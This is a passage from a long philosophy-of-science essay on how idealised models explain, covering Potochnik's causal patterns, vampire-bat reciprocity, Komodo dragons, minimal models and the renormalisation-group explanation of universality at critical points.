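This seems a good answer to the general charge that optimality models distort selection. Whether it works for the eiders is an empirical question, and it is harder to settle than the same question about gases. Physicists can add molecular forces back into a model of a gas and calculate the effect, but nobody has an accurate model of how eiders evolved. The claim that the distortions are harmless is therefore partly a guess, though the model's good fit to the birds' behaviour supports it.

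### Perfectly rational oil companies

The reply also works only if the loosened premise is cohesive, and Weatherson doubts that this holds in economics. Weatherson's example is a set of auctions for oil drilling rights in parts of the Gulf of Mexico. Companies that already drilled next door made large profits on average, while the others roughly broke even. The economists Hendricks and Porter explained this in 1988 using a simple game. In the game, an area is worth x, which lies between 0 and 1. The company next door knows x, and its rival knows only that every value is equally likely.

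In equilibrium, where neither company can do better by changing its strategy alone, the informed company bids x/2 and the rival picks a bid at random between 0 and 1/2. If the rival bids b, it wins only when x is less than 2b. The areas it wins are worth b on average, which is what it pays, so it breaks even.

The usual justification for expecting companies to bid like this is the assumption that they are perfectly rational. No company is, so Strevens has to find a looser premise that is true. Perhaps the companies were rational enough to work out these bids. Perhaps they feared that their strategies would leak and chose ones that would be safe if they did. Or perhaps companies that bid differently went out of business. Like the eggs and the vodka, these are separate causal processes with no obvious intermediate cases connecting them, but the economists' explanation seems good even if nobody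 knows which process occurred.

Strevens does allow explanations to contain "black boxes", parts whose workings are left unspecified. An explanation could treat the reasons for the companies' bids as a black box. But Strevens would then have to say why "something Sam swallowed" is not an equally good black box. Weatherson still suspects that something like Strevens's account is right.

### Idealised models as comparisons

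Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, agree that modellers sometimes idealise a factor, such as friction or air resistance, to show that it is irrelevant. But they describe a case in which an idealisation helped scientists see that a factor *was* relevant.

Ultraviolet light knocks electrons off hydrogen and helium atoms in the thin gas between galaxies, which heats the gas, and the atoms later recapture electrons. Many simulations assume that the loss and recapture of electrons are always in balance. Puchwein, Bolton and colleagues (2014), in *The photoheating of the intergalactic medium in synthesis models*, ran simulations with and without this assumption, using the same ultraviolet light and the same rates of recapture.

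The assumption is very accurate once the light has stripped electrons from most of the atoms, but not while it is still doing so. When the light brightens, a simulation with the assumption strips atoms instantly until the new balance is reached. Only atoms that still have electrons can absorb the light, and few of them are left, so the simulation underestimates the heating. Without the assumption, the stripping takes time and the gas becomes much hotter. This difference appears when hydrogen and helium atoms lose their first electrons, roughly 300 million years after the Big Bang in these simulations, and again when helium atoms lose their second, between about 1.2 and 1.8 billion years after it.

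Jebeile and Kennedy conclude that the astrophysicists needed the idealised simulation as well as the realistic one, because only comparing the two showed how much the delay matters. They regard explaining as something scientists do with models, so a more accurate model is not always enough for an explanation.

The example is more convincing about how scientists find explanations than about what explanations contain. The simulation with the false assumption served as a control, like the untreated group in a drug trial, and the one without it explains why the gas became so hot. Strevens could accept this, since changing a factor to see whether the outcome still follows is close to the test for difference-makers in *Depth*. The measured temperatures could not have replaced the comparison between the simulations, because for part of the period the idealised simulation fitted one set of measurements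 better, which Puchwein and colleagues call "largely a coincidence".

A harder case for Strevens would be a scientist who knowingly distorts a difference-maker, has no more accurate model for comparison and still explains something. Potochnik thinks scientists often idealise factors that matter because they are interested in other factors.

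## Potochnik's account: causal patterns and many aims

In *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, Potochnik (2017) defends idealising even factors that make a difference. Potochnik argues that the causes of any event stretch back indefinitely, that several act at once, and that they often influence one another, so people cannot keep track of them all. But they can grasp and use simple patterns, such as that heating a sealed can raises the pressure in it. Scientists make these patterns easier to see by misdescribing the parts of a system that they are not asking about.

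Danne (2018), in *Idealizations in Science and Interventionist Causation*, describes a similar example from the book, a railway map that shows the stations through San Francisco evenly spaced along a straight line. The real layout is different, but the false spacing makes it easy to see the order of the stops and count how many are left. The map would mislead anyone who wanted to walk from one station to the next.

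### Dependence and scope

Potochnik says that scientists look for causal patterns, which are regularities that can have exceptions and may hold only in certain conditions. To say what makes these patterns causal, Potochnik uses James Woodward's idea of an intervention. An intervention on a factor X, with respect to another factor Y, is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. If some intervention on X would change Y, then X is a cause of Y. For example, heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside, so the temperature is a cause of the pressure. Storms often follow a fall in a barometer's reading, but pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on a storm, so the reading is not a cause of the storm.

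Someone who knows a causal pattern knows what depends on what, and over what range of conditions. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik gives the example of a cup of coffee that has cooled to 21 °C after four hours in a 21 °C office. A detailed explanation would give the coffee's volume, its starting temperature of 77 °C and the rates at which it lost heat by evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation. A shorter explanation is that the office is at 21 °C and the coffee has been there for hours. The shorter explanation leaves out nearly the whole process, but anyone who hears it can work out that cold tea would also have ended up at 21 °C, and that the coffee would be colder in a colder room. The detailed explanation does not show which of its details could have been different without changing the result.

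Danne objects that Woodward's account of causes has strange consequences. Suppose someone who fears a poison attack takes an antidote, and the attack never happens. On Woodward's account, Danne argues, the antidote still counts as a cause of the person's survival. This is less of a problem for Potochnik than for Woodward, because she does not rely on the details of his theory and mainly needs a way to tell dependence from mere correlation.

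### Three conditions for understanding

According to Potochnik, a person understands a phenomenon if:

1. the person grasps a causal pattern, including roughly where it holds;
2. the phenomenon embodies the pattern, which means that it fits the pattern at least approximately; and
3. the pattern is the one the person is asking about.

Nobody can use PV = nRT to understand the pressure of a gas that is about to turn into a liquid, however enlightening the equation feels, because the gas does not embody that pattern. Every phenomenon also embodies many patterns, so a person can know a true one that doesn't answer their question. The can of hairspray in the hot car embodies the gas law but also the greenhouse effect, in which sunlight gets in through the car's windows more easily than infrared radiation gets out. The gas law helps explain why the can burst, but a driver who asks why the car is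 hotter than the street needs to know about the greenhouse effect.

People can ask different questions about a single event. In an example Potochnik invented, a vervet monkey hears another monkey's alarm call and runs up a tree. Someone who asks why it ran needs to know about the call. Someone who asks why it chose the tree over the bushes needs to know that the call was about a snake and not an eagle. Someone who asks why it ignored an earlier call needs to know that the call came from a young monkey whose calls the others do not yet trust.

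Potochnik also requires an explanation to be adequate, because a causal pattern can be of interest without being a good enough explanation. For example, some variants of the BDNF gene affect how people respond to social stress and make them more likely to start smoking, but having such a variant does not by itself explain why a particular teenager started. As Danne reports the requirement, the causal pattern and the idealised assumptions must together entail what one is trying to explain, though not with strict logical necessity, since causal patterns have exceptions.

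### When a false assumption is acceptable

Potochnik also proposes a test for false assumptions, adapted from Catherine Elgin's idea of claims that are "true enough". An assumption is acceptable if its departure from the truth is insignificant, given its role in the model and what people are using the model for.

The role matters because a chemist can assume that molecules have no size when deriving the gas law, but would be wrong to assert it. As for the purpose, Potochnik discusses Elgin's example of Snell's law in *The Diverse Aims of Science*. The law describes how light bends as it passes from one material into another, and is strictly true only of materials with the same optical properties in every direction. For other materials, it may still be adequate for someone studying refraction in general, but not for someone tracing a particular ray.

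The assumption that a population is infinite is a more important example. Suppose some bacteria in a population belong to a variant that leaves 1 per cent more offspring per generation than the rest. In an infinite population, the ratio of the variant to the rest grows by exactly 1 per cent per generation, so the variant takes about 440 generations to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the population. With an advantage of 2 per cent, it takes about 220. This makes it easy to see how the speed of evolution depends on the strength of selection.

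In a finite population, chance, or genetic drift, also plays a part. Let N be the number of bacteria, s the variant's advantage and p its share of the population at the start. By Motoo Kimura's standard approximation, the probability that the variant eventually takes over completely is

(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

If s is 0.01 and p is 0.1, the variant is practically certain to take over a population of 10,000. In a population of 100, its chance is only about 21 per cent, and otherwise it dies out. With no advantage, its chance would be 10 per cent.

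Whether a biologist can treat these populations as infinite depends on what the biologist wants to know:

- **The role of drift.** The assumption is useless here. Drift typically changes the variant's share by about 3 percentage points in a generation in a population of 100, and not at all in an infinite one.
- **All the important influences on the outcome.** The assumption is acceptable for 10,000 bacteria but not for 100.
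- **The role of selection.** Potochnik thinks that the assumption is usually acceptable even if drift affected the outcome, so long as drift did not swamp selection.

Potochnik disagrees with Strevens on the last claim, since Strevens would not idealise drift where it makes a difference. The population of 100 is a difficult case for Potochnik's claim. Selection doubles the variant's chance of taking over, so it clearly matters, but the infinite model makes the takeover certain, which exaggerates what selection can do. Kimura's formula gives a better idea of selection's contribution because it includes drift. The infinite model still shows the direction of selection and how its effect depends on s.

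### Why vampire bats share blood

One of the book's longer examples is food-sharing among vampire bats, in which a bat that has fed sometimes regurgitates blood for a hungry one. According to a Macmillan biology textbook, the bats can recognise more than a hundred individuals, tend to repay those that have fed them, and generally do not feed strangers. Danne lists three kinds of model that biologists use for this behaviour. In models of kin selection, bats help relatives, who share their genes. In models of group selection, groups that share food do better than groups that do not. In models of reciprocal altruism, bats help those that will help them in return.

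The standard model of reciprocal altruism is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two animals each choose whether to help the other. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single round, refusing scores higher whatever the other animal does. But if there is a probability w after each round that the two will meet again, an animal can play tit-for-tat, helping in the first round and then copying whatever the other did last.

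Suppose nearly every animal plays tit-for-tat. Could a newcomer with a different strategy do better? Because tit-for-tat responds only to the last move, the newcomer's best strategy must be to help every time, to refuse every time, or to alternate between refusing and helping. The expected scores are:

- always helping: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w), which is also what tit-for-tat scores against itself
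- always refusing: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)
- alternating: 5 + 0 + 5w² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − w²)

Tit-for-tat does at least as well as always refusing if w is at least 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating if 3(1 + w) is at least 5, that is, if w is at least 2/3. So if w is at least 2/3, meaning that pairs meet at least three times on average, no newcomer can do better than tit-for-tat.

| Probability of meeting again | Average number of rounds | Tit-for-tat | Always refusing | Alternating |
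|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

To get from these game scores to evolution, biologists assume that each strategy reproduces in proportion to its score and that offspring play exactly as their parent did, as if bats reproduced asexually. Potochnik, in *Truth and Reality*, counts the assumption that a trait "reproduces to its degree of success" among the familiar idealisations. The assumption is false of bats, which have two parents, and this can matter. For example, many children of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have no copies or two. If tit-for-tat depended on a similar combination of gene copies, it might not stay common even with the highest score.

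The false assumption keeps all this out of the model, so the threshold depends only on the payoffs and w. The pattern is then easy to see: reciprocal help becomes stable when animals are likely enough to meet again. The model also applies to any animal whose more successful strategies become more common, whatever its genes are like, and social scientists can use it for people who copy successful behaviour. Biologists can find out whether vampire bats fit the pattern only by studying bats.

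The model also assumes an infinite population, so it leaves out one way cooperation can collapse. When everyone around them helps, animals that always help do as well as tit-for-tat players. In a finite population, these constant helpers can become common by chance, and animals that always refuse can then exploit them. Assuming an infinite population is therefore unsuitable for explaining why cooperation lasts or breaks down in a small colony.

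### "Rampant and unchecked"

Potochnik describes idealisations in science as "rampant and unchecked". She calls them rampant because they occur throughout the best scientific work and stand in even for important causes, and unchecked because scientists make little effort to remove them or control their influence.

Currie, in *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, questions whether idealisations are so common if the word covers only distortions. Treating a sexual population as asexual is a distortion. But models of cooperation also assume that a trait affects every animal's fitness equally, which Currie thinks is more like an abstraction because it uses an average and ignores the variation. The philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla, in Mapping Ignorance's *Misunderstanding idealization, truth, and understanding (1)*, would reserve the word for limiting cases that a modeller can approach step by step,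 as larger and larger populations approach an infinite one. He argues that on Potochnik's broader definition, "idealisation is rampant" means only that scientific laws are not strictly true, which every philosophy student learns in the first term.

The criticism would be fair if that were all Potochnik claimed. But Potochnik also claims that a less accurate explanation can be better than a more accurate one, and that an assumption can be crucial to an explanation without being even roughly true. Neither claim is a truism, and neither depends on exactly where the line between distortion and omission falls.

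Zamora Bonilla also objects to the word "unchecked", arguing that scientists know which idealisations their models contain and what problems these can cause, not least because their colleagues keep pointing them out. This seems right, but Potochnik can accept it. Luo and Chua argue that the book rules out only complete de-idealisation, in which scientists would have to show that every factor they idealised or left out is unimportant. They agree that scientists do not do this. Scientists can still make other checks, as a physicist does by working out the range over which the ideal gas law is accurate.

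Potochnik's own conditions seem to require some checking. A scientist needs at least a rough idea of how large the neglected effects are to tell whether a gas embodies the pattern PV = nRT, or whether drift has outweighed selection. "Unchecked" is therefore too strong for the idealisations in any explanation that scientists have good reason to accept.

### Understanding before truth

Scientists keep using idealised models even when they have more accurate ones. Potochnik concludes from this that the ultimate epistemic aim of science, its aim in trying to find things out, is understanding rather than truth, and that understanding takes priority when the two conflict. For example, PV = nRT applies to gases with different values of a and b in the van der Waals equation, so it shows something these gases have in common. Potochnik's more recent *Abandoning Veritism* puts the burden of proof on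 those who think explanations must be true.

Truth and understanding do not always conflict. Some snakes have vestigial leg bones, and someone who knows about evolution can understand why just from being told that snakes are descended from lizards, which is true.

Potochnik describes understanding as both a psychological state and an achievement. On the psychological side, Potochnik cites research suggesting that looking for explanations improves people's understanding by drawing their attention to broad patterns. The same research suggests that this can make people overgeneralise, which is a good reason to require that a phenomenon really embody the pattern.

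Zamora Bonilla, in *Models, representation, and idealization*, replies that science can still aim at truth while using false models. A research team that chooses a cheap calculator over a more accurate, expensive one may still care about mistakes. Scientists have also accepted more accurate accounts that were harder to understand. As astronomers learned more, for instance, their catalogues of the kinds of objects in the sky became longer and messier.

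The calculator example is a weak objection, since Potochnik denies that scientists are indifferent to truth and agrees that they trade accuracy against other goals. The example of the astronomers is a stronger objection, because they did not go back to the tidier catalogue. Potochnik could reply that the tidier catalogue gave only a feeling of understanding, since it did not fit the sky. But then which catalogue gave real understanding depended on facts about the sky. It is therefore hard to separate the aims of understanding and truth as sharply as the book does in its chapter "Science Isn't after the Truth".

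Scientists have other aims, such as making predictions and advising people who need to act quickly. Potochnik argues that these aims often conflict, and that different models serve different aims best. An evolutionary biologist studying selection in a population of 100 animals may leave out drift, but a conservation manager trying to save the same animals cannot. A group of climate models with different assumptions may help scientists make predictions without helping them understand how the climate works.

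The patterns scientists look for also depend on who they are and what they care about. Danne reports that the book's example is the study of primates, where research topics and even field observations changed as women entered a mostly male discipline.

Potochnik does not expect all these models to fit together into one consistent picture. Many physicists hope for a unified theory and would find this too pessimistic. But scientists would probably keep using the simpler models even if a unified theory succeeded, since they kept using the ideal gas law after van der Waals published a more accurate equation in 1873.

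### Komodo dragons and other one-off histories

Currie argues that Potochnik underrates explanations that describe what happened on one occasion. Currie's example is the question of why a predator as large as the Komodo dragon, a lizard that weighs up to 70 kilograms, lives on a few small Indonesian islands.

In 2001 the biologists Burness, Diamond and Flannery found a pattern in the sizes of the largest animals that had lived on various islands and continents in the last 65,000 years. The largest animals were bigger where there was more land. For a given area, plant-eaters were the biggest, followed by cold-blooded meat-eaters and then warm-blooded ones, which need more food. According to their model, the island of Flores could support a warm-blooded top predator of only about 5 kilograms. The much larger Komodo dragon can live there because it uses little energy.

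The other kind of answer is a history. On one hypothesis, the dragons are the last survivors of a group of giant lizards that evolved in Australia and spread to the islands. On another, their ancestors were smaller and grew large after they arrived. Both histories involve many causal patterns, including patterns of migration and extinction. But Currie argues that these patterns only give us reason to believe the history, while the history itself explains the dragons and holds together because it is about a single lineage.

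Potochnik does allow that tracing a particular process can explain an outcome. If the outcome depends on many factors, and a slight change to any one of them would have altered it, there may be no other explanation. The causal pattern then has a very narrow scope. The explanation of the snakes' leg bones is also historical, though it succeeds only for someone who already knows how evolution works in general.

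This answers part of the objection. However, Potochnik expects scientists to pursue such detailed explanations "only in special circumstances", in a passage that Currie quotes, and Currie replies that they are common. It is also a stretch to call something that happened once a pattern. One can say that any similar lineage in the same circumstances would have had a similar fate, but people can learn from the dragons' history why there are dragons on Flores without knowing whether this is true.

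### Whether the patterns are real

Potochnik is a realist about causal patterns, holding that they exist whether or not anyone studies them and that scientists know some of them. Strictly speaking, this is not knowledge of the phenomena themselves. If someone squeezes a balloon to half its volume and the pressure doubles, then according to Potochnik we can understand this by using PV = nRT, but we cannot know that PV = nRT in the balloon, because it is not exactly true there. We can, however, know that the air in the balloon embodies the pattern the law describes.

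Currie thinks this means that science aims at truth. The claim that animals with larger home ranges live at lower densities is only roughly right about particular populations, but it is true of the pattern. Potochnik also says that scientists know truths about patterns, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. One could go further and say that anyone who knows that the air embodies a pattern knows a truth about the air. Potochnik comes close to granting this by requiring the causal claims in an explanation to be approximately true, though they can be far from complete. If so, knowing patterns is closer to knowing phenomena than it first seemed.

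This requirement also helps with the worry that scientists could claim to understand anything by treating it as if it were something else. Blood is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, and probably not because redness helped animals to survive. A biologist who modelled the colour of blood as the best solution to some problem would not gain another kind of understanding of it, because blood would not embody the model's pattern. Potochnik accepts that some scientific conjectures are wrong because the patterns they describe do not exist.

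A common argument against realism is that most past theories turned out to be false, so present ones probably will too. Potochnik replies that scientists with false theories may still have discovered real patterns. The Bohr–Sommerfeld model, which was wrong about orbits but right about hydrogen's energies, seems to be an example. Potochnik admits that this reply needs support from detailed historical cases. The reply also shares a weakness with McMullin's argument, since we cannot tell from a theory's success which part of it is right.

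In *Understanding the success of science*, Pincock argues that Potochnik cannot defend this realism. His example is the electroscope, an instrument with two thin gold leaves that spread apart when a charged object comes near. Physicists explain this by saying that the leaves contain charged particles too small to see, and that like charges repel. To claim to know this, an experimenter must be able to show that the effect does not depend on the experimenter or on the interests of other scientists.

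On Potochnik's account, what counts as understanding depends partly on the researchers' interests. Pincock concludes that researchers could never separate what they understand from those interests, and compares this to a drug trial without a control group. Suppose that 90 per cent of people with some disease recover within a week, and that 95 per cent of the 500 people who take a new drug recover in that time. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the drug helped or people recovered because they believed they were being treated.

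In *Different Ways to be a Realist*, Potochnik answers that researchers' interests determine which patterns they want to know about, but not which patterns exist. One laboratory's discovery may be no help to another because the second has different questions, but the pattern still holds.

This seems a good answer, but it does not address Pincock's second argument. Realists usually infer that charged particles exist from their role in the best explanation of how the gold leaves behave. For Potochnik, which explanation is best depends partly on what an audience needs. But the fact that an explanation meets those needs is not evidence that the things it mentions exist.

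Woodward's idea of an intervention may solve this problem. A control group shows whether a drug makes a difference, whatever the researchers find interesting. In the same way, physicists can change the charge on an object or its distance from the electroscope and see whether the leaves move as expected. If they do, that is evidence for a causal pattern even if nobody needs the explanation. Such evidence is most direct for things that people can observe and change, so it may not be enough to establish claims about unobservable particles. Pincock says that Potochnik has no way to defend the claim that scientists know of unobservable causal patterns, but he does not deny the claim itself.

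Someone can also know that a pattern is real, and where it holds, without knowing why different things share it. Helium and carbon dioxide have very different molecules, but at low pressures both closely follow PV = nRT.

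## Minimal models, universality and infinite limits

Different thin gases behave alike because their molecules are far apart most of the time, so it hardly matters what the molecules are like. Very different materials can also behave alike when their molecules are close together and interact strongly, but then it is much harder to see why the differences don't matter. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss such cases in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They argue that a model can explain the behaviour of things it hardly resembles if someone can show that the differences are irrelevant to that behaviour. They call such a model a minimal model.

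Strevens also wants explanations to leave out whatever is irrelevant, but he thinks a model explains because it is right about the difference-makers. Batterman and Rice think a minimal model explains because of the argument that everything else is irrelevant.

### A fluid on a grid

Their main example is a lattice gas, a computer model of a flowing fluid. Its particles can move in only six directions on a hexagonal grid. At each time step, every particle moves to the next point on the grid. If particles meet and their momenta add up to zero, as when two collide head-on, they all turn through 60 degrees.

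No real molecule moves like this, but averaged over thousands of particles and steps, the flow looks like that of a real fluid. When water flows slowly through a straight pipe of radius R, its speed at a distance r from the middle is

v = v₀(1 − r²/R²),

where v₀ is the speed in the middle. Halfway to the wall, the water moves at three-quarters of v₀. The lattice gas produces the same curve.

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, lists three features that the lattice gas shares with water: locality (particles affect only their neighbours), conservation (collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum) and symmetry (the fluid behaves the same way in every direction). The grid is hexagonal to provide this symmetry. An earlier lattice gas used a square grid with four directions, and its flow depended on the grid's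 orientation.

Batterman and Rice think listing these features is not enough. They want to know why the features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different fluids share these features.

They ask the same questions about R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a newborn male will have, on average, more offspring than a newborn female. Parents disposed to have sons then have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the advantage disappears. The explanation applies to species that mate in very different ways, provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If a son took twice the resources of a daughter, the population would settle at one son for every two daughters.

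### Fluids and magnets with the same exponent

The best-studied case is the critical point of a fluid. If someone heats water in a strong, sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour above it denser. At 647 kelvin and about 220 times atmospheric pressure, the two become indistinguishable. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 304 kelvin and a little over 70 times atmospheric pressure. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour is proportional to

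((T_c − T)/T_c)^β.

The number β is a critical exponent. T_c varies from fluid to fluid, but β does not. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids against temperature, measuring both as fractions of their critical values, and all the points fell on one curve. Magnets lose their magnetism at a critical temperature of their own, and in some of them the magnetisation shrinks with the same exponent. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, gives these values, which date from 1971:

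| System | β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theories (computed) | 0.5 |
| Ising model in two dimensions (computed) | 0.125 |
| Ising model in three dimensions (computed) | 0.315 |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon (measured) | 0.35 |
| Superfluid helium (measured) | 0.359 |

Physicists have since computed a β of about 0.326 for the three-dimensional Ising model. Measurements on fluids, and on magnets whose atoms line up along a single axis, agree closely with this value. These systems therefore form a universality class, a group of systems that differ in detail but share large-scale behaviour. Superfluid helium belongs to a different class, with a β of about 0.35, although Batterman puts it in this one. The data from 1971 were too rough to show the difference.

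The van der Waals equation is a mean-field theory, which means that it treats each molecule as responding to the average effect of all the others. If a fluid gets a thousand times closer to its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks by a factor of 32 according to the van der Waals equation, and by a factor of 9.5 according to the Ising model. The second figure is about right, so a grid of arrows is more accurate here than an equation with terms for the size and attraction of molecules. Near the critical point, a fluid contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapour inside larger droplets, and an average over the whole fluid leaves out this structure. The Ising model includes it, if an up arrow represents a small region with a molecule in it and a down arrow represents an empty one.

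### Removing every second spin

Physicists explain this agreement using renormalisation, a method of repeatedly redescribing a system in less detail. The easiest example is an Ising model in one dimension, a long chain of arrows called spins. Each spin s is +1 (up) or −1 (down), and two neighbours have an energy of −J if they agree and +J if they disagree. At temperature T, the probability of any arrangement is proportional to the product of e^(Kss′) over all pairs of neighbouring spins s and s′, where K = J/kT and k is Boltzmann's constant. K is large if the spins affect each other strongly or the temperature is low.

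Take three spins in a row, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and suppose we want to know only about the outer two. Adding up the two possibilities for s₂ gives

e^(K(s₁+s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁+s₃)).

This comes to e^(2K) + e^(−2K) if the outer spins agree and 2 if they disagree. The outer spins therefore behave exactly as if they were neighbours with a new coupling K′, where

e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K))/2.

The same equation has a simpler form:

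tanh K′ = tanh² K.

Here tanh K is the probability that two neighbours agree minus the probability that they disagree. For K = 1 it is 0.76, so for spins two places apart it is 0.76², or 0.58, which corresponds to a K′ of 0.66. Now remove every second spin along the whole chain, and then do it again:

| Times repeated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from K = 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
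| Starting from K = 2 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Both chains approach K = 0, where each spin is independent of the others. K = 0 is a fixed point, a value that the procedure leaves unchanged. The only other fixed point is infinite K, which corresponds to absolute zero.

The one-dimensional chain has no phase transition at any positive temperature. However strongly neighbours affect each other, spins far enough apart are practically independent, so the chain never becomes magnetic. Breaking the chain into an up part and a down part raises its energy by 2J however long the parts are, and a long chain has so many places for a break that some always occur.

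In two or more dimensions, the energy needed to turn over a patch of spins grows with the length or area of its boundary. Large patches are therefore rare at low temperatures, and the spins can stay aligned. On a square grid, this happens when K is above about 0.44. Coarse-graining (redescribing the system in less detail) makes K grow if it starts above this value and shrink if it starts below. If K starts exactly at this value, the couplings approach a new fixed point between the two extremes.

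The calculation is also harder, because removing spins creates new couplings between spins that were not neighbours, and physicists must track or approximate these couplings. One common method, due to Leo Kadanoff, divides the grid into blocks of, say, nine spins and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of the nine did.

Changing the microscopic details of a model changes its starting couplings. Letting each spin also affect its next-nearest neighbours, for example, changes the critical temperature. But at that temperature the couplings still approach the same fixed point, and the effect of the extra detail shrinks with each step. The critical exponents depend on how quickly couplings move away from the fixed point when they start slightly off it, so they are the same for every system whose couplings approach that point. They also depend on the number of dimensions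 and the symmetry of the order, such as whether the spins line up along one axis or can point in any direction.

The central limit theorem is a more familiar case that works in much the same way. The average of many dice rolls and the average of many coin tosses both follow a bell curve, although a die and a coin are different, because only the mean and the spread of the individual results still matter as more are added. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) treats this theorem together with critical points, and describes universality as the loss of microscopic information under repeated renormalisation.

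### Lange's objections and McKenna's defence

Marc Lange replied to Batterman and Rice in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), and McKenna defended them in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021).

Lange objects that their account makes explanation run in both directions. If the lattice gas explains how water flows because the two belong to the same universality class, then water should also explain how the lattice gas flows, but scientists never explain a simple model by citing a messy real system. McKenna answers that neither explains the other. Scientists want to explain why so many different systems flow alike, and they do so by showing that renormalisation takes all of them to the same fixed point.

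This removes the asymmetry problem but loses much of what made the account surprising. If the lattice gas is not what explains, it is not a caricature that explains. The argument about the universality class correctly describes the lattice gas as one member among many, so someone who thinks explanations must be true can accept the argument.

Lange also argues that the account is a version of the view it was meant to replace, because ending up at the same fixed point is itself a feature the model and its targets share. McKenna grants that this can be called a common feature, but says that citing it explains nothing without an account of how the procedure removes the irrelevant details. McKenna adds that a modeller cannot learn from the shared fixed point which parts of the model have to be accurate.

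Finally, Lange asks why an explanation has to answer Batterman and Rice's further questions. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody has explained the symmetry. McKenna replies that without those answers, the match between the lattice gas and real pipes could be a coincidence, and engineers would not know how far to rely on it. That is a good reason to want evidence that the details are irrelevant, but it does not make the evidence part of the explanation.

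### Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls

Povich goes further than Lange by trying to fit minimal models into an ordinary account of explanation. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. A model of a plain sphere explains this because it represents their shape accurately enough. The explanation works without our knowing why colour is irrelevant to rolling, and there may be no good answer to why apples and bowling balls are both round. Povich also argues that if an explanation failed whenever it cited something that itself needed explaining, there would be a regress and nearly every explanation would fail.

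Povich also doubts that renormalisation can answer the three questions. In Povich's view, it shows *that* certain details are irrelevant but not *why* they are, and it does not explain why a given fluid has the features it has. Liquid crystals, for instance, flow differently from water because their molecules are often rod-shaped and favour one direction, and physicists had to study liquid crystals to discover this.

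On Povich's own account, a model explains if it correctly represents what the outcome depends on, so that people can use it to work out how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. This is close to Woodward's view, except that the dependence need not be causal. For example, under Kleiber's law an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to its mass raised to a power of about 3/4. On one explanation, the exponent is d/(d + 1), where d is the number of dimensions the animal has. This dependence on d is not causal, because nobody can intervene on an animal to change how many dimensions it has.

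For magnets, though, something like this intervention is possible. Experimenters can make films so thin that they behave almost as if two-dimensional, and for the right materials β is then close to 1/8. So it may be too quick to call explanations of universality non-causal, and Sullivan (2019) argues in *Universality caused* that philosophers have not given good reasons to do so. A physicist who uses mathematics to predict where a billiard ball will go is still giving a causal explanation, because the mathematics represents causes. But if a father cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, the main reason is the mathematical fact that 23 is not divisible by three.

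### Why those features?

Batterman replies to Lange, and to a similar objection from the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger, that naming the common features leaves out the hardest part of explaining universality. A universality class of this kind depends, by definition, only on dimension and symmetry, so an explanation of universality has to show why it depends on those and nothing else. Batterman quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer powerful enough to calculate a material's exponents directly from quantum mechanics. Even if the answer were right, Fisher wrote, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case".

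The rolling example seems convincing partly because everyone already knows that colour doesn't affect rolling. But nobody could have guessed that the strength of the forces between molecules doesn't affect β, since it does affect the temperature at which a fluid boils. The Ising chain also counts against Povich's claim that renormalisation shows only that details are irrelevant, because the equation tanh K′ = tanh² K shows how the starting value of K loses its influence. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, and repeated squaring brings it as close to 0 as one likes.

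How much an explanation has to include probably depends on the question. The number of dimensions can explain why xenon's exponent β is 0.326 and not 0.125. To explain why xenon and a magnet have the same β, we need to know why their differences don't matter, so Batterman and Rice are right to ask about the irrelevant details. They also ask why so many fluids share the relevant features, but answering that seems optional, as Lange and Povich say. We can explain why all three-dimensional fluids have the same β without explaining why they are three-dimensional.

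Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, raises a different problem. Separate explanations of why each system behaves as it does can all be correct without explaining why the systems behave alike. Franklin argues that block-by-block renormalisation gives only these separate explanations. Physicists apply it to one representative model for each universality class, such as the Ising model, and then assume that xenon belongs to the same class. Franklin prefers a version of renormalisation that starts from a more general formula. The formula describes a smoothly varying quantity that can stand for density or magnetisation, and its terms can represent many different systems.

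Batterman objects that this formula already leaves out the molecular details and has the symmetry built in, so physicists who start from it assume universality rather than explain it. Each side has found much the same gap in the other's preferred method. To close it, physicists would have to start from the actual atoms of xenon and of a magnet and derive the simpler description of each. Franklin admits that in practice they cannot write down formulas that include all the details distinguishing one member of a class from another. The close agreement between computed and measured exponents is strong evidence that xenon belongs in the Ising class, but the explanation of why it does is still incomplete.

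### Why physicists assume infinitely many particles

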